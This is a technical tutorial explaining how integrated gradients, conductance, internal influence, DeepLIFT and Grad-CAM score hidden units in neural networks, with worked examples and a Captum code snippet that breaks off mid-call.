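# Layer and neuron attribution in PyTorch: how integrated gradients and related importance scores work, and what they can and cannot show

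## Background: gradients, baselines and the idea of an importance score

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers through many simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants in those steps, but nobody records what the intermediate results stand for. Attribution methods recover a little of that meaning by dividing one number from the network's output among the pixels, words or intermediate results that went into it. Each gets a score for how much it contributed. Layer and neuron attribution scores the intermediate results. Captum, an open-source library for the PyTorch programming framework, includes many of the common methods.

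Importance scores can help researchers find flaws in a network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed them for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, and noticed that several atoms had identical scores although they had different neighbours. This suggested a flaw, and inspecting the network's design showed that it never fully combined the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. Researchers often want scores to go further and identify the part of the network that produces a behaviour.

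### Layers, units, targets and gradients

We can write the trained network as a function $F$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a number. The network computes in stages called layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. A unit is one hidden quantity that gets a score. It is usually a single neuron, meaning one number in a layer's output. In image networks it is often a convolutional filter, which applies the same small pattern-matching calculation at every position in the image. A unit's activation is its value on a given input.

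Anyone can cut the network at a layer of their choice and write

$$F(x) = G(H(x)).$$

Here $H$ is everything up to and including the chosen layer, $y = H(x)$ is the list of activations at that layer, and $G$ is everything after it. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) call this division of the network a slice in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. Choosing a different layer changes which units can be scored but does not change $F$.

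Most networks return several numbers, and an attribution explains only one of them, called the target. Captum's *FAQ* describes a classifier with three classes, which produces three numbers per example, so the user has to choose the target. The usual choice is a class's score before the softmax, the final step that converts the scores of all classes into probabilities adding up to one. One reason to use the score instead of the probability is that a class's probability can rise just because another class's score fell.

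The choice of target can change which units score as most important. Leino and colleagues looked for influential units in an image classifier shown a sports car. When the target was the output for "sports car", the top two units corresponded to the wheel and the side of the car. When the target was the difference between the outputs for "sports car" and "convertible", the top unit corresponded to the hard top. These results don't conflict, because the two targets are different quantities.

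The basic tool for scoring is the gradient, the rate at which the target changes when one quantity moves by a tiny amount and everything else at its level stays fixed. Software computes the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass through the network. For a linear function, gradients are enough to score the inputs. If $F = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and the input is $(2, 1)$, then gradient times value gives $6$ for the first input and $-2$ for the second, which add up to the output, $4$. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore treat gradient times value as a reasonable starting point for networks too, but it goes wrong because networks are not linear.

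### Three questions about importance

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* divides attribution methods into three groups. Primary attribution scores inputs by their effect on the output, such as how much each pixel raises the score for "cat". Layer attribution scores hidden units by their effect on the output. Neuron attribution scores inputs by their effect on a particular hidden unit, regardless of how that unit affects the output. The names can mislead, because someone who wants to know how important a neuron is has to look under "layer attribution", not "neuron attribution".

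Even official material blurs the distinction between what drives a hidden unit and what a layer contributes to the output. PyTorch's *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021) describes layer attribution as attributing the activity of hidden layers to features of the input. But the code that follows passes the predicted class as the target, so the numbers it returns concern the layer's contribution to that class score.

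The chain rule shows how the three questions fit together:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j} \cdot \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The left side relates an input to the output. On the right, $\partial G / \partial y_j$ relates hidden unit $j$ to the output, and $\partial H_j / \partial x_i$ relates the input to the unit. An input can strongly activate a unit that has no effect on the output, so a picture of what activates a unit is not evidence that the unit affects the output.

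### Saturation and integrated gradients

Saturation occurs when the gradient for a unit is near zero although the output depends on that unit. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ and one hidden unit $y = 2x$, and the target is the output $z = \min(y, 1)$. At $x = 1$, the hidden activation is $2$ and the output is $1$. Moving $x$ to $0.99$ or $1.01$ leaves the output at $1$, so the gradient is $0$ for both the input and the hidden unit. Multiplying the gradient by the activation still gives $0$. But the output depends entirely on $x$, and would be $0$ at $x = 0$.

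The example comes from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), which introduced conductance, a score for hidden units. Both that paper and the version published in 2019 have $\max(y, 1)$ where they should have $\min(y, 1)$. With the maximum, the output at $x = 1$ would be $2$ and its slope $2$, so the output would not saturate.

The solution is to compare the actual input with another input, called the baseline and written $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate this by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Their baseline for images is a black picture. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the network, with zeros. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*,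 suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used all zeros for handwritten digits, where zero is the background, but for DNA sequences they used the average letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence. Running the baseline through the network also gives baseline activations for every hidden layer, $y' = H(x')$.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, collects slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. The score of input $i$ is

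$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position along the straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the point at $\alpha = 0.3$ is the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The integral is the average slope with respect to input $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is how much input $i$ changes from one end to the other.

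In the saturation example, with baseline $0$, the point at $\alpha$ is $x = \alpha$ and the output there is $\min(2\alpha, 1)$. The slope is $2$ for the first half of the line and $0$ for the second. The average slope is $1$ and the distance from the baseline is $1$, so the score, their product, is $1$.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at evenly spaced points. Five points, at $0.2, 0.4, \dots, 1$, have slopes $2, 2, 0, 0, 0$, which average $0.8$. Twenty-five points give $0.96$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though a strongly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

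One can tell that $0.8$ is off without knowing the true integral, because the exact scores have a known total:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property is called completeness. To prove it, let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all inputs of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the slope for input $i$ at that point. Integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$, and integrating the sum term by term gives the scores. Isolated corners, like the one in $\min(2\alpha, 1)$, don't affect the integral. In the example, the scores should add up to $1 - 0 = 1$, so the five-point estimate falls $0.2$ short, which can be fixed by using more points.

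*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) formally defines a baseline attribution method as any rule that takes an input, a baseline and a function and returns a list of numbers. This definition doesn't require the numbers to reflect contributions, so additional requirements such as completeness are needed to narrow the set of methods. Completeness constrains only the sum of the numbers, not how the method divides it.

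### From a score to a cause

Leino and colleagues present their influence scores as a way to find the learned concepts that cause a network to behave as it does on a class of images. Work on language models also commonly uses importance scores to identify causes. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard method as scoring every neuron, keeping the highest-scoring ones, and then suppressing or amplifying them to check the effect. It treats its own gradient score as an approximation of how much the target probability would drop if a neuron were set to zero, and so as a workable proxy for causal importance.

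There is some disagreement about whether such scores are causal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify gradient methods as associational and grant them causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose. That seems right for causes in the world the data describe. Causes inside a network are an easier case because anyone with the weights can change a unit's value and rerun everything after it. The claim "this unit causes the output" then has a plain meaning, but inferring it from a high score requires four premises.

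1. The software computed the score correctly, and the baseline fits the question.
2. The score equals what would happen to the output if someone changed the unit.
3. The change in question is one that the network handles as it handles ordinary inputs.
4. The unit is a meaningful part of the computation.

If all four hold, the unit causes the behaviour in the direction and by the amount its score indicates. If any of them fails, the unit may still be a cause, but the score doesn't show that it is.

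It is easy to check whether the arithmetic is correct, but much harder to check whether the baseline fits the question. Sarpong and Commey take the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each factor $1/2$. With baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives $0$ to the first and $1$ to the second, because only the second differs between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct, but for different comparisons. A poorly fitting baseline can also hide relevant features. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even in a picture of a blackbird. The mismatch can be large in practice, and *FlyHack* (2026) found that the size of a score is meaningful only for the intervention the score was built to match.

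A unit's score may not equal the effect of changing that unit. The two match in the saturation example, where setting the hidden unit from $2$ to its baseline of $0$ lowers the output by exactly $1$, but that layer has only one unit. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs whose output amounts to $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. At $(1, 1)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each input a score of $1/2$. Setting either input alone to zero leaves the output at $1$, and setting both to zero lowers it by $1$. So neither score matches the effect of changing that input alone, although their sum matches the effect of changing both.

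*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the gradient at each point on the line is the effect, per unit of change, of slightly changing one quantity while the others stay fixed. Integrated gradients averages these effects along a line on which all the quantities change together, and in general that average need not equal the effect of one large change to one unit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that with the right baseline, completeness lets integrated gradients reproduce an interchange intervention, which replaces hidden activations with their values on another input and is known in language model research as activation patching. In other cases the agreement has to be measured, and it varies. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a rank correlation between gradient scores and causal importance of 0.72 on one task and 0.27 on another.

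Even if the score correctly predicts the effect of a change, the change may put the network in a state that never arises in normal use. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about tests that alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure the drop in output. The output might drop simply because nothing in training resembled the altered image. In the product example, if the two inputs are always equal in real data, setting one of them to zero produces $(1, 0)$, an input that never occurs and for which training has not constrained the output. The effect on the output is real, but it may have little to do with how the network arrives at its usual answers.

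The last premise concerns the unit being scored. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* constructs a small network that adds four numbers, such as $3, 4, 5$ and $2$. One hidden unit holds $3 + 4$ and another holds $5 + 2$, so each has an activation of $7$ and gets a score of $7$. The scores measure each unit's contribution exactly but don't show which sum it holds. Dhamdhere and colleagues say in the 2019 version of their paper that their claims are about importance and not interpretability, though they acknowledge that people mainly study a neuron's importance to interpret its function. A single neuron may also be too small a unit to score. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compared importance scores from two halves of the same data and found almost no agreement for single neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78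 for groups of about a hundred.

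## Scores for hidden units, defined and compared

Captum lists ten methods for scoring the units of a layer, and they can give the same unit very different scores. Most of the gradient-based methods differ in the activations at which they take the gradient and in what they multiply it by.

The differences show up even in a very small network with one input $x$, a hidden layer of two units, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, and an output equal to their product. In the notation above, $H(x) = (x, x^2)$, $G = h_1 h_2$ and $F(x) = x^3$. The baseline is $0$ and the input is $1$, so both activations and the output go from $0$ to $1$. The gradient of $G$ with respect to $h_1$ is $h_2$, and its gradient with respect to $h_2$ is $h_1$.

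### Activation and gradient times activation

The simplest score is the activation itself, which gives $1$ and $1$ here. It measures how strongly the unit responded. The target doesn't appear in the formula, so a unit gets the same score whichever class we want to explain. Many networks also pass each unit through a ReLU, the function $\max(z, 0)$, whose output is never negative. As Dhamdhere and colleagues point out, the activation of such a unit can't show whether the unit raises or lowers the network's output.

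Gradient times activation brings in the target:

$$y_j \cdot \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}, \quad \text{with the gradient at the actual activations } y.$$

This product estimates how much the output would fall if unit $j$ went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. Shrikumar et al. (2017) note that the same product for inputs implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros.

In the example the scores are again $1$ and $1$. Each score equals the effect of removing its unit, since setting either $h_1$ or $h_2$ to zero takes the product from $1$ to $0$. The estimate is exact because a product is linear in each factor while the other stays fixed. The scores add up to $2$, although the output is only $1$, because both include the same drop. Scores that divide the output of $1$ between the two units therefore cannot both equal the effect of removing the corresponding unit.

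The estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between zero and the actual activation. Saturation, where the final slope is zero, makes the score too small. The score can also be too large. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a network with a single hidden unit $y = x$ and the output $\max(y - 1, 0)$, which stays at $0$ until $y$ passes $1$ and then rises with slope $1$. At the input $1.01$, the output is only $0.01$, but the unit's score is $1.01$. At $0.99$, just below the threshold, its score is $0$.

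Both versions of their paper give the input as $1 - \varepsilon$. The gradient there is zero, so the score is also zero and does not overshoot. Shrikumar and colleagues give the same example correctly, with the threshold at $10$.

Dhamdhere and colleagues add that an extension of the example would give the score the wrong sign. One such case is the output $y - 3\max(y - 0.9, 0)$ at $y = 1$. The output is $0.7$, up from $0$ at $y = 0$, but it falls once $y$ passes $0.9$, so the slope at $y = 1$ is $-2$, and so is the score.

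### Internal influence

Internal influence replaces the gradient at one point with an average over many. Leino and colleagues, who introduced it, let the user choose a probability distribution $P$ over inputs and define the influence of unit $j$ as

$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\right|_{H(x)} P(x)\, dx.$$

If $P$ puts all its weight on one image, this is the ordinary gradient. If $P$ covers all images of cats, it shows which units the "cat" output is generally sensitive to. $P$ can also cover the straight line from a baseline to the input evenly. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this last version in their comparisons, and Captum implements it. Writing $y(\alpha) = H(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the layer's activations when the input is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, we get

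$$\mathrm{Inf}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\big(y(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the activations at $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$. The gradient for $h_1$ is $\alpha^2$, which averages $1/3$, and the gradient for $h_2$ is $\alpha$, which averages $1/2$. These averages don't add up to the output, and the definition doesn't require them to.

Leino and colleagues derive their formula from axioms. For scores of inputs there are three:

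- In a linear model, the score of an input is its coefficient.
- If two functions have the same slope for an input wherever $P$ puts its weight, that input gets the same score in both.
- If $P$ is a mixture of distributions, the score is the same mixture of their scores.

Only the average gradient satisfies all three axioms. To see why, first consider a $P$ that puts all its weight on one point. We can replace the function with a linear one that has the same slope there. The second axiom guarantees that the score doesn't change, and the first that it equals the slope. Any $P$ is a mixture of single points, so the score is the average slope by the third axiom. Two more axioms extend this to hidden units. One makes a unit's score independent of how we slice the rest of the network. The other requires that a hidden unit that perfectly reproduces an input get the score that input would get.

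Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose the hidden unit is $y = -x$ and the output is $y$ itself. Raising the input from the baseline $0$ to $1$ lowers the output from $0$ to $-1$. The gradient of the output with respect to the unit is $+1$ everywhere, so the unit's internal influence is $+1$ for every input. The score is positive even though the unit, the only one in its layer, is responsible for the whole drop.

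Leino and colleagues reply that attribution divides up an amount of output, while influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit. They see no reason why sensitivities should add up to the change in output. They also point to cooperative game theory, which has two standard measures of a voter's power. Only one of them is complete, and the right choice depends on how independent the voters are.

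I think the reply succeeds, because the output does rise when $y$ rises, so $+1$ is a correct sensitivity. But then a high influence doesn't show that the unit did anything on this input, since the unit may not have moved from its baseline value. The axioms can't determine which kind of score to use, because the first axiom already requires the score to be a coefficient, while completeness requires a coefficient times a value.

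### Conductance

Conductance takes the integrated gradients of the inputs and divides each input's score among the hidden units through which it reaches the output. The chain rule does the dividing. Substituting it into the formula for integrated gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \sum_j \; (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

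with every derivative at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Dhamdhere and colleagues define the $j$-th term of the sum as the conductance of unit $j$ for input $i$, written $\mathrm{Cond}_i^j$. Adding these over all inputs gives the unit's total conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^j = \sum_i \mathrm{Cond}_i^j.$$

A network with two inputs illustrates the calculation. Its hidden units are $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and its output is $y_1 y_2$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(2, 1)$, the output rises from $0$ to $3$, and the conductances are as follows:

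| | through $y_1$ | through $y_2$ | integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| from $x_1$ | $1$ | $3$ | $4$ |
| from $x_2$ | $1/2$ | $-3/2$ | $-1$ |
| total conductance | $3/2$ | $3/2$ | $3$ |

Each row adds up to one input's integrated gradient, and each column adds up to one unit's total conductance. Each set of totals adds up to the change in output, so conductance satisfies completeness, as integrated gradients do.

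The individual entries help identify what a unit responds to. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. They looked for filters that had high conductance on "this is not good", mostly from the words "not good", and found three. They then ran the network on about 4,000 other sentences and collected those that gave any of the three filters high conductance. Many of these sentences contained negations or other qualifying words, though there were some stray errors. A different set of filters responded to "not bad".

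Computing conductance directly from its definition is slow because it requires the derivative of every unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote that their TensorFlow implementation "didn't scale very well". Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that total conductance can be computed without those derivatives. Their proof rearranges the formula in three steps.

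First, input $i$ moves along the line at a constant rate, so $x_i - x'_i$ is the derivative of its position with respect to $\alpha$. Call that position $x_i(\alpha)$. The factor can then go inside the integral:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^j = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d x_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

Second, $\partial G / \partial y_j$ doesn't depend on $i$, so it comes out of the sum:

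$$\mathrm{Cond}^j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d x_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\right) d\alpha.$$

Third, by the chain rule, the sum in brackets is the rate at which unit $j$'s own activation changes as $\alpha$ increases:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\big(y(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d y_j(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

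To compute this score, we move the input from the baseline to its actual value in small steps, multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the unit's activation during that step, and add up the results. This is a path integral over the layer's activations. It is an example of what Lundstrom and colleagues call a path method, which does the same along any piecewise smooth curve between two points. The shortcut gives only the column totals of the table above, not the individual entries.

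The path form also shows how conductance differs from internal influence. Both use the same gradients at the same points, but conductance weights each gradient by how fast the activation is moving. When $y = -x$, the activation moves at rate $-1$, so the conductance is $-1$, as it should be. In the overshoot case, the gradient is zero until the activation passes $1$, so only the last $\varepsilon$ of movement counts and the conductance is $\varepsilon$. In the main example, $h_1$ has gradient $\alpha^2$ and moves at rate $1$, while $h_2$ has gradient $\alpha$ and moves at rate $2\alpha$:

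$$\mathrm{Cond}^1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac13, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}^2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac23.$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared how well the scores select filters that distinguish classes of images. They used four sets of five labels, with about 30 training and 20 test images per label. For each method, they trained a linear classifier on only the highest-scoring filters. With five filters, overall accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With twenty filters, conductance reached 88% and gradient times activation 84%, a small gap given roughly 400 test images.

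The result favours conductance when only a few filters are allowed, but it is weak evidence that those filters drive the original network's predictions. The new classifier can use any filter whose activation differs between classes, even one that has no effect on the original network's output.

### Straight and curved paths

A more direct way to extend integrated gradients to a hidden layer is to treat the layer as if it were the input. Layer integrated gradients does this by drawing a straight line from the baseline activations $y'$ to the actual activations $y$:

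$$\mathrm{LIG}_j = (y_j - y'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\big(y' + t(y - y')\big)\, dt.$$

In the example, the line runs from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ through the points $(t, t)$. Each unit's gradient at $t$ is the other unit's activation, $t$, which averages $1/2$ along the line. So both units get $1/2$, whereas conductance gives $1/3$ and $2/3$.

Both pairs add up to $1$ because the two paths share their endpoints and completeness holds along any smooth path. The earlier proof still works if each unit's rate of movement replaces its fixed distance from the baseline. The route determines how the total divides between the units. Conductance follows the curve $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, on which $h_2$ lags behind $h_1$. Halfway along, $h_1$ is at $0.5$ and $h_2$ only at $0.25$. Most of the movement of $h_2$ therefore comes when $h_1$ is large and each step of $h_2$ adds more to the product.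 On the straight line, the two units rise together and share the output equally.

| Score | Gradient taken | Multiplied by | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | not used | – | $1$ | $1$ | $2$ |
| Gradient times activation | at the actual activations | activation | $1$ | $1$ | $2$ |
| Internal influence | along the curve | nothing | $1/3$ | $1/2$ | $5/6$ |
| Conductance | along the curve | movement at each step | $1/3$ | $2/3$ | $1$ |
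| Layer integrated gradients | along the straight line | total change in activation | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1$ |
| *Effect of setting the unit to zero* | – | – | $1$ | $1$ | $2$ |

The path affects the scores only when units interact. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each unit, such as $h_1^2 + 3h_2$, then each unit's score is the change in its own term, whichever path is used. The two scores also agree if the activations move in a straight line as the input does, which they do when everything up to the layer is linear.

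One argument for the curve is that each point on it comes from some input. The straight line passes through $(0.5, 0.5)$, which no input can produce, because $h_2$ is always the square of $h_1$. Layer integrated gradients therefore depends on how the later layers behave on activations that the earlier layers never produce. This advantage of the curve is limited, because the inputs that produce it may themselves be unnatural, such as a photograph at 30% of its brightness.

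Dhamdhere and colleagues give a second argument in the 2019 version of their paper. They require that if a group of hidden units depends only on a certain group of inputs, the two groups should get the same total score. They call this partition consistency, and prove that no method using a single fixed path through the hidden layer can satisfy it when the inputs' scores come from integrated gradients. A fixed path, such as a straight line, does not depend on how the earlier layers compute the activations.

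The proof uses a network with $y_1 = x_1^2$, $y_2 = x_2$ and output $\sqrt{y_1}\, y_2$, which equals $x_1 x_2$ for positive inputs. With baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, integrated gradients gives each input $1/2$. Since $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, it should also get $1/2$. But along the straight line $(y_1, y_2) = (t, t)$, the gradient with respect to $y_1$ is $\tfrac12 t^{-1/2} \cdot t = \tfrac12\sqrt{t}$, which integrates to $1/3$. The paper gives $2/3$ because it drops the factor of $\tfrac12$, but both values differ from the required $1/2$. Conductance gives $y_1$ the correct $1/2$.

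The curve has a drawback of its own. A unit's activation can rise and then fall back as the input moves, so a unit can have the same activation at the baseline and at the input and still get a score. Take $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x - x^2$, with output $h_1 h_2$. At $x = 1$, $h_2$ is $0$, just as it was at the baseline. Its conductance is

$$\int_0^1 \alpha(1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = -\frac16,$$

and $h_1$ gets $+\tfrac16$ to balance it. Replacing $h_2$ with its baseline value would change nothing, because it already has that value. Layer integrated gradients gives it $0$. Lundstrom and colleagues make the general point that when a path can double back, completeness no longer ensures that a lone changed quantity gets the credit for a changed output.

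Which score to use depends on the question. Conductance describes how a change in the input reaches the output through the layer. Layer integrated gradients describes how the later layers turn one set of activations into another, whatever produced them, so it comes closer to showing what would happen if someone changed the activations directly. But the last row of the table shows that neither score equals the effect of removing a unit, even in this tiny network.

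### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues in 2017, avoids the integral by using only the differences between the actual and baseline activations. Let $\Delta y_j = y_j - y'_j$ be this difference for unit $j$, and let $\Delta t$ be the change in the target. Each unit gets a contribution $C_j$, and the contributions must add up to $\Delta t$, so DeepLIFT also satisfies completeness. The ratio $m_j = C_j / \Delta y_j$ is the unit's multiplier. It is like a gradient, but taken over the whole distance from the baseline instead of a tiny step.

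Multipliers obey a chain rule like the one for gradients. If inputs $x_i$ feed units $y_j$, which feed an output $z$, then

$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\; m_{y_j \to z}.$$

One backward pass therefore gives the multiplier of every unit in every layer, and multiplying it by $\Delta y_j$ gives the unit's score. The method only needs rules for individual operations. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear function $f$ of a single quantity $z$, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule uses

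$$m = \frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'}.$$

This is the slope of the straight line between two points on the graph of $f$. In the earlier saturation example, $z$ goes from $0$ to $2$ and $\min(z, 1)$ goes from $0$ to $1$, so the multiplier is $1/2$ and the score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. In the overshoot case, the multiplier is $\varepsilon / (1 + \varepsilon)$, and multiplying it by the activation $1 + \varepsilon$ gives a score of $\varepsilon$. Rescale gives the correct score in both cases without sampling any points in between.

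It does less well when positive and negative contributions partly cancel inside a nonlinearity. Suppose the later layers compute the smaller of two activations as

$$\min(y_1, y_2) = y_1 - \max(y_1 - y_2,\, 0).$$

Suppose $y_1 = 3$ and $y_2 = 2$, with both at $0$ in the baseline. The ReLU's input is $3 - 2 = 1$, which passes through unchanged, so the Rescale multiplier is $1$. $y_1$ contributes $3$ directly and $-3$ through the ReLU, for a total of $0$, and $y_2$ is credited with the whole output of $2$. Layer integrated gradients gives the same answer, because $y_2$ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline. But setting either unit to zero would reduce the output from $2$ to $0$.

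The RevealCancel rule addresses this by separating the positive part of the change, $\Delta z^+$, from the negative part, $\Delta z^-$. The positive part's effect is

$$\Delta f^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(z' + \Delta z^+) - f(z')\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z' + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - f(z' + \Delta z^-)\big],$$

and the formula for $\Delta f^-$ swaps the two parts. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) puts the idea in words: the rule averages the effect of the positive part before and after the negative part has been added. Here $\Delta z^+ = 3$ and $\Delta z^- = -2$, so

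$$\Delta f^+ = \tfrac12(3 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 2, \qquad \Delta f^- = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 3) = -1.$$

Subtracting these from the direct contributions gives $3 - 2 = 1$ for $y_1$ and $0 - (-1) = 1$ for $y_2$, so the two units share the output equally.

Rescale is sometimes the better choice. If a unit fires only above a threshold and everything below it is noise, Rescale assigns no importance to that noise, while RevealCancel may assign it some because the positive part alone would have crossed the threshold. Captum's *Layer Attribution* offers only Rescale. Neither rule covers the product of two units, so DeepLIFT as published has no score for the main example.

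DeepLIFT can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection when they introduced integrated gradients. For non-negative activations, $\max(y_1 - 1 - y_2,\, 0)$ and $\max(\max(y_1 - 1, 0) - y_2,\, 0)$ are the same function. With baseline $(0, 0)$ and activations $(3, 1)$, both output $1$. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ scores of $1.5$ and $-0.5$ in the first form, but $2$ and $-1$ in the second. Removing a unit has the same effect in both forms, so the two sets of scores cannot both measure that effect correctly.

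### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is in Captum's list of layer methods, but it produces a map of locations and not a score for each unit. It applies to convolutional layers, where every filter has an activation at each position in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient for each filter $k$ over all $Z$ positions, and then use these averages as weights:

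$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L_p = \max\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_p,\; 0\Big).$$

Here $A^k_p$ is the activation of filter $k$ at position $p$. $L$ has one number per position, on a $14 \times 14$ grid for the last convolutional layer of the networks in the paper. Users usually enlarge this grid and lay it over the image. Taking the maximum with zero removes positions that count against the class, which often belong to another object. Captum applies this step only on request, so its maps include negative values by default.

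Because the formula adds up all the filters at each position, the map can't show which filter mattered. The weights $w_k$ give one number per filter, but they are average gradients, so they measure sensitivity, as internal influence does.

Averaging the gradients over positions can also credit the wrong position. Suppose a layer has one filter and two positions, with activations $4$ and $0$, and the target is twice the activation at the second position. The gradients are $0$ and $2$, which average $1$, so the map is $(4, 0)$. It highlights the first position, which has no effect on the target. Gradient times activation would give $0$ at both positions.

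The averaging loses no information in networks that themselves average each filter's activations over positions before a final linear step, because each filter's gradient is then the same at every position. Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, CAM, that worked only for such networks. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well their maps locate objects by drawing a box around the brightest region and comparing it with the true box in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error rate for the top prediction was 56.5%, against 61.1% for a method based on pixel gradients. This supports using Grad-CAM for its intended purpose, finding where in an image the evidence for a class lies.

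### Two meanings of "neuron integrated gradients"

Shrikumar and colleagues (2018) use the name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" for their path form of total conductance, which scores a hidden unit by its contribution to the network's output. Captum's `NeuronIntegratedGradients`, under *Neuron Attribution*, is ordinary integrated gradients with the neuron's activation as the target, so it scores the inputs rather than the neuron.

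In the main example, where $h_2 = x^2$, the score defined by Shrikumar and colleagues is $2/3$, the unit's share of the output. Captum's `NeuronIntegratedGradients` instead gives the input $x$ a score of $1$, because $h_2$ rises from $0$ to $1$. That score would still be $1$ if the output did not depend on $h_2$.

Captum's `LayerConductance` computes total conductance, and `NeuronConductance` breaks one unit's conductance down by input. Dhamdhere and colleagues (2019) confusingly describe the method of Shrikumar and colleagues (2018) as a different extension of integrated gradients that treats the hidden layer as the input. That description also fits `LayerIntegratedGradients`, which follows the straight line. The 2018 method follows the curve and gives the same numbers as total conductance.

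## How Captum and similar libraries compute the scores

Most of the scores in the last section are integrals, which software has to approximate with sums. A high score can be evidence about a cause only if that approximation is good. Captum's approximations usually are, but its conductance code is less accurate than you would expect from the default settings. Several options also change what a score means without raising an error.

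### One interface for every method

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, presented the library as a way to apply attribution methods to any PyTorch model, because earlier attribution libraries supported PyTorch poorly. Every method follows the same pattern. The user creates an object from the model, naming a hidden layer if the method belongs to the layer or neuron family, and then calls the object's `attribute()` function with an input, a baseline and a target. The main example above, with hidden units $x$ and $x^2$ and their product as the output, takes only a few lines:

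```python
import torch
from captum.attr import LayerConductance

class Hidden(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.cat([x, x**2], dim=1)

class Net(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.hidden = Hidden()
    def forward(self, x):
        h = self.hidden(x)
        return h[:, 0] * h[:, 1]

net = Net()
scores, delta = LayerConductance(net, net.hidden).attribute(
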